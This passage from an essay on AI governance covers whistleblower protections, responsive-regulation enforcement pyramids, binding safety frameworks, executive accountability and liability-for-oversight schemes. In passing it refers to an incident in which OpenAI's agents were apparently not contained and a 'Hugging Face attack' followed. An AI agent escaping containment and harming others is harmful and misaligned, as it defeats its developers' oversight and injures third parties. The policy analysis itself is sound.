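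Companies can make it easier for staff to stay and object. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy and a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing such an agreement. Whistleblower law protects some people who go to the authorities, but an employee who only argues against a launch also needs managers who will not penalise them for it.

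### Regulators who respond to conduct

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way for the law to encourage good intentions without relying on them. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom with advice and persuasion. If the company resists, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

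Ayres and Braithwaite thought that punishing every mistake would teach well-meaning companies to hide things, while a regulator who only persuaded would be easy to cheat. They expected mild measures such as persuasion to settle most cases, provided that companies believed the regulator could escalate to its most severe penalties. The European Commission's powers roughly follow this pattern. California could apply the same idea by responding to OpenAI's report of the September incident with technical questions and a visit, and saving penalties for an incident the company had concealed.

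The main weakness of responsive regulation is that the regulator must be able to tell real cooperation from a good imitation. With a closed system, the company supplies most of the evidence. Short and Toffel's results suggest that regulators therefore need to inspect companies frequently, even those that seem to be behaving well.

### Making promises binding

The law can also turn a voluntary promise into a duty. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated a broken privacy promise as a deceptive business practice. In 2012 Facebook settled such a case by accepting a binding order about how it handled users' data. After the commission concluded that Facebook had violated the order, the company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion.

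SB 53 does something similar for safety frameworks, but without the agency approval that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Under their "enforced self-regulation", a company writes its own rules, an agency approves them or sends them back, and the law then punishes any breach. California's officials cannot reject a framework for being too weak if it covers the required topics.

As with larger fines, the main weakness is that companies will promise less, and their existing documents suggest how they might do it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. There are innocent reasons for this, since a statute's definitions may not suit a company's research. But it lets a company put modest promises in the binding document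 and ambitious ones in a document it can change more freely. Giving an agency the power to approve the binding document would help prevent this.

### Holding executives responsible

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers, who could say that a failure had been somebody else's job. Since March 2016, each senior manager of a British bank has had a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

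In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for failures before a computer upgrade that locked many customers out of their accounts. The second case is closer to AI because regulators fined a technology executive for relying too readily on a supplier's assurances that its systems were ready.

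A similar law for AI could require each frontier developer to name the people responsible for containing models in tests, monitoring internal agents and reporting incidents. This would fill a gap, since the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a model's release independently of the company's executives. The law would also give the people named a reason to refuse when a colleague wants to skip a test, and a strong argument for refusing.

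The main weakness is that regulators must prove a banker failed to take reasonable steps. Parliament originally planned to make bankers prove that they had taken them, but it dropped the idea before the rules took effect. Proving a failure is slow, and regulators have brought few cases. It would be harder still in AI, where experts disagree about what counts as a reasonable precaution. Executives might also respond by collecting paperwork to protect themselves, or by naming someone without the power to stop a launch as the responsible executive.

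### Overseers in exchange for protection

One approach rewards companies that accept supervision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to check whether developers meet a high standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did could not face tort claims over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

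This approach resembles Hadfield's regulatory market and California's SB 813, but the protection from lawsuits gives a reluctant company a financial reason to take part. The bodies could also look at a company's research practices and internal models, and help rivals exchange safety information they might hesitate to share directly because of competition law.

The scheme's main weakness is that it attracts developers only to the extent that it takes valuable legal claims from the people they might injure. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of owing $2 billion for harm that a customer caused with its model. Protection from liability is worth 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million a year, so the company should join if supervision costs less than that. But if the harm happens, the people who suffered it cannot recover the $2 billion from the developer. If plaintiffs rarely win such cases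 and the chance of owing the money is only 0.1%, protection is worth $2 million a year and few companies will join.

Legislators could reduce this drawback by requiring members to pay into a compensation fund, or by withdrawing protection from a company that misled its overseer. The protection would not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, because no customer had misused the model. Hugging Face could still have sued, so OpenAI would still have had a reason to contain its agents properly.
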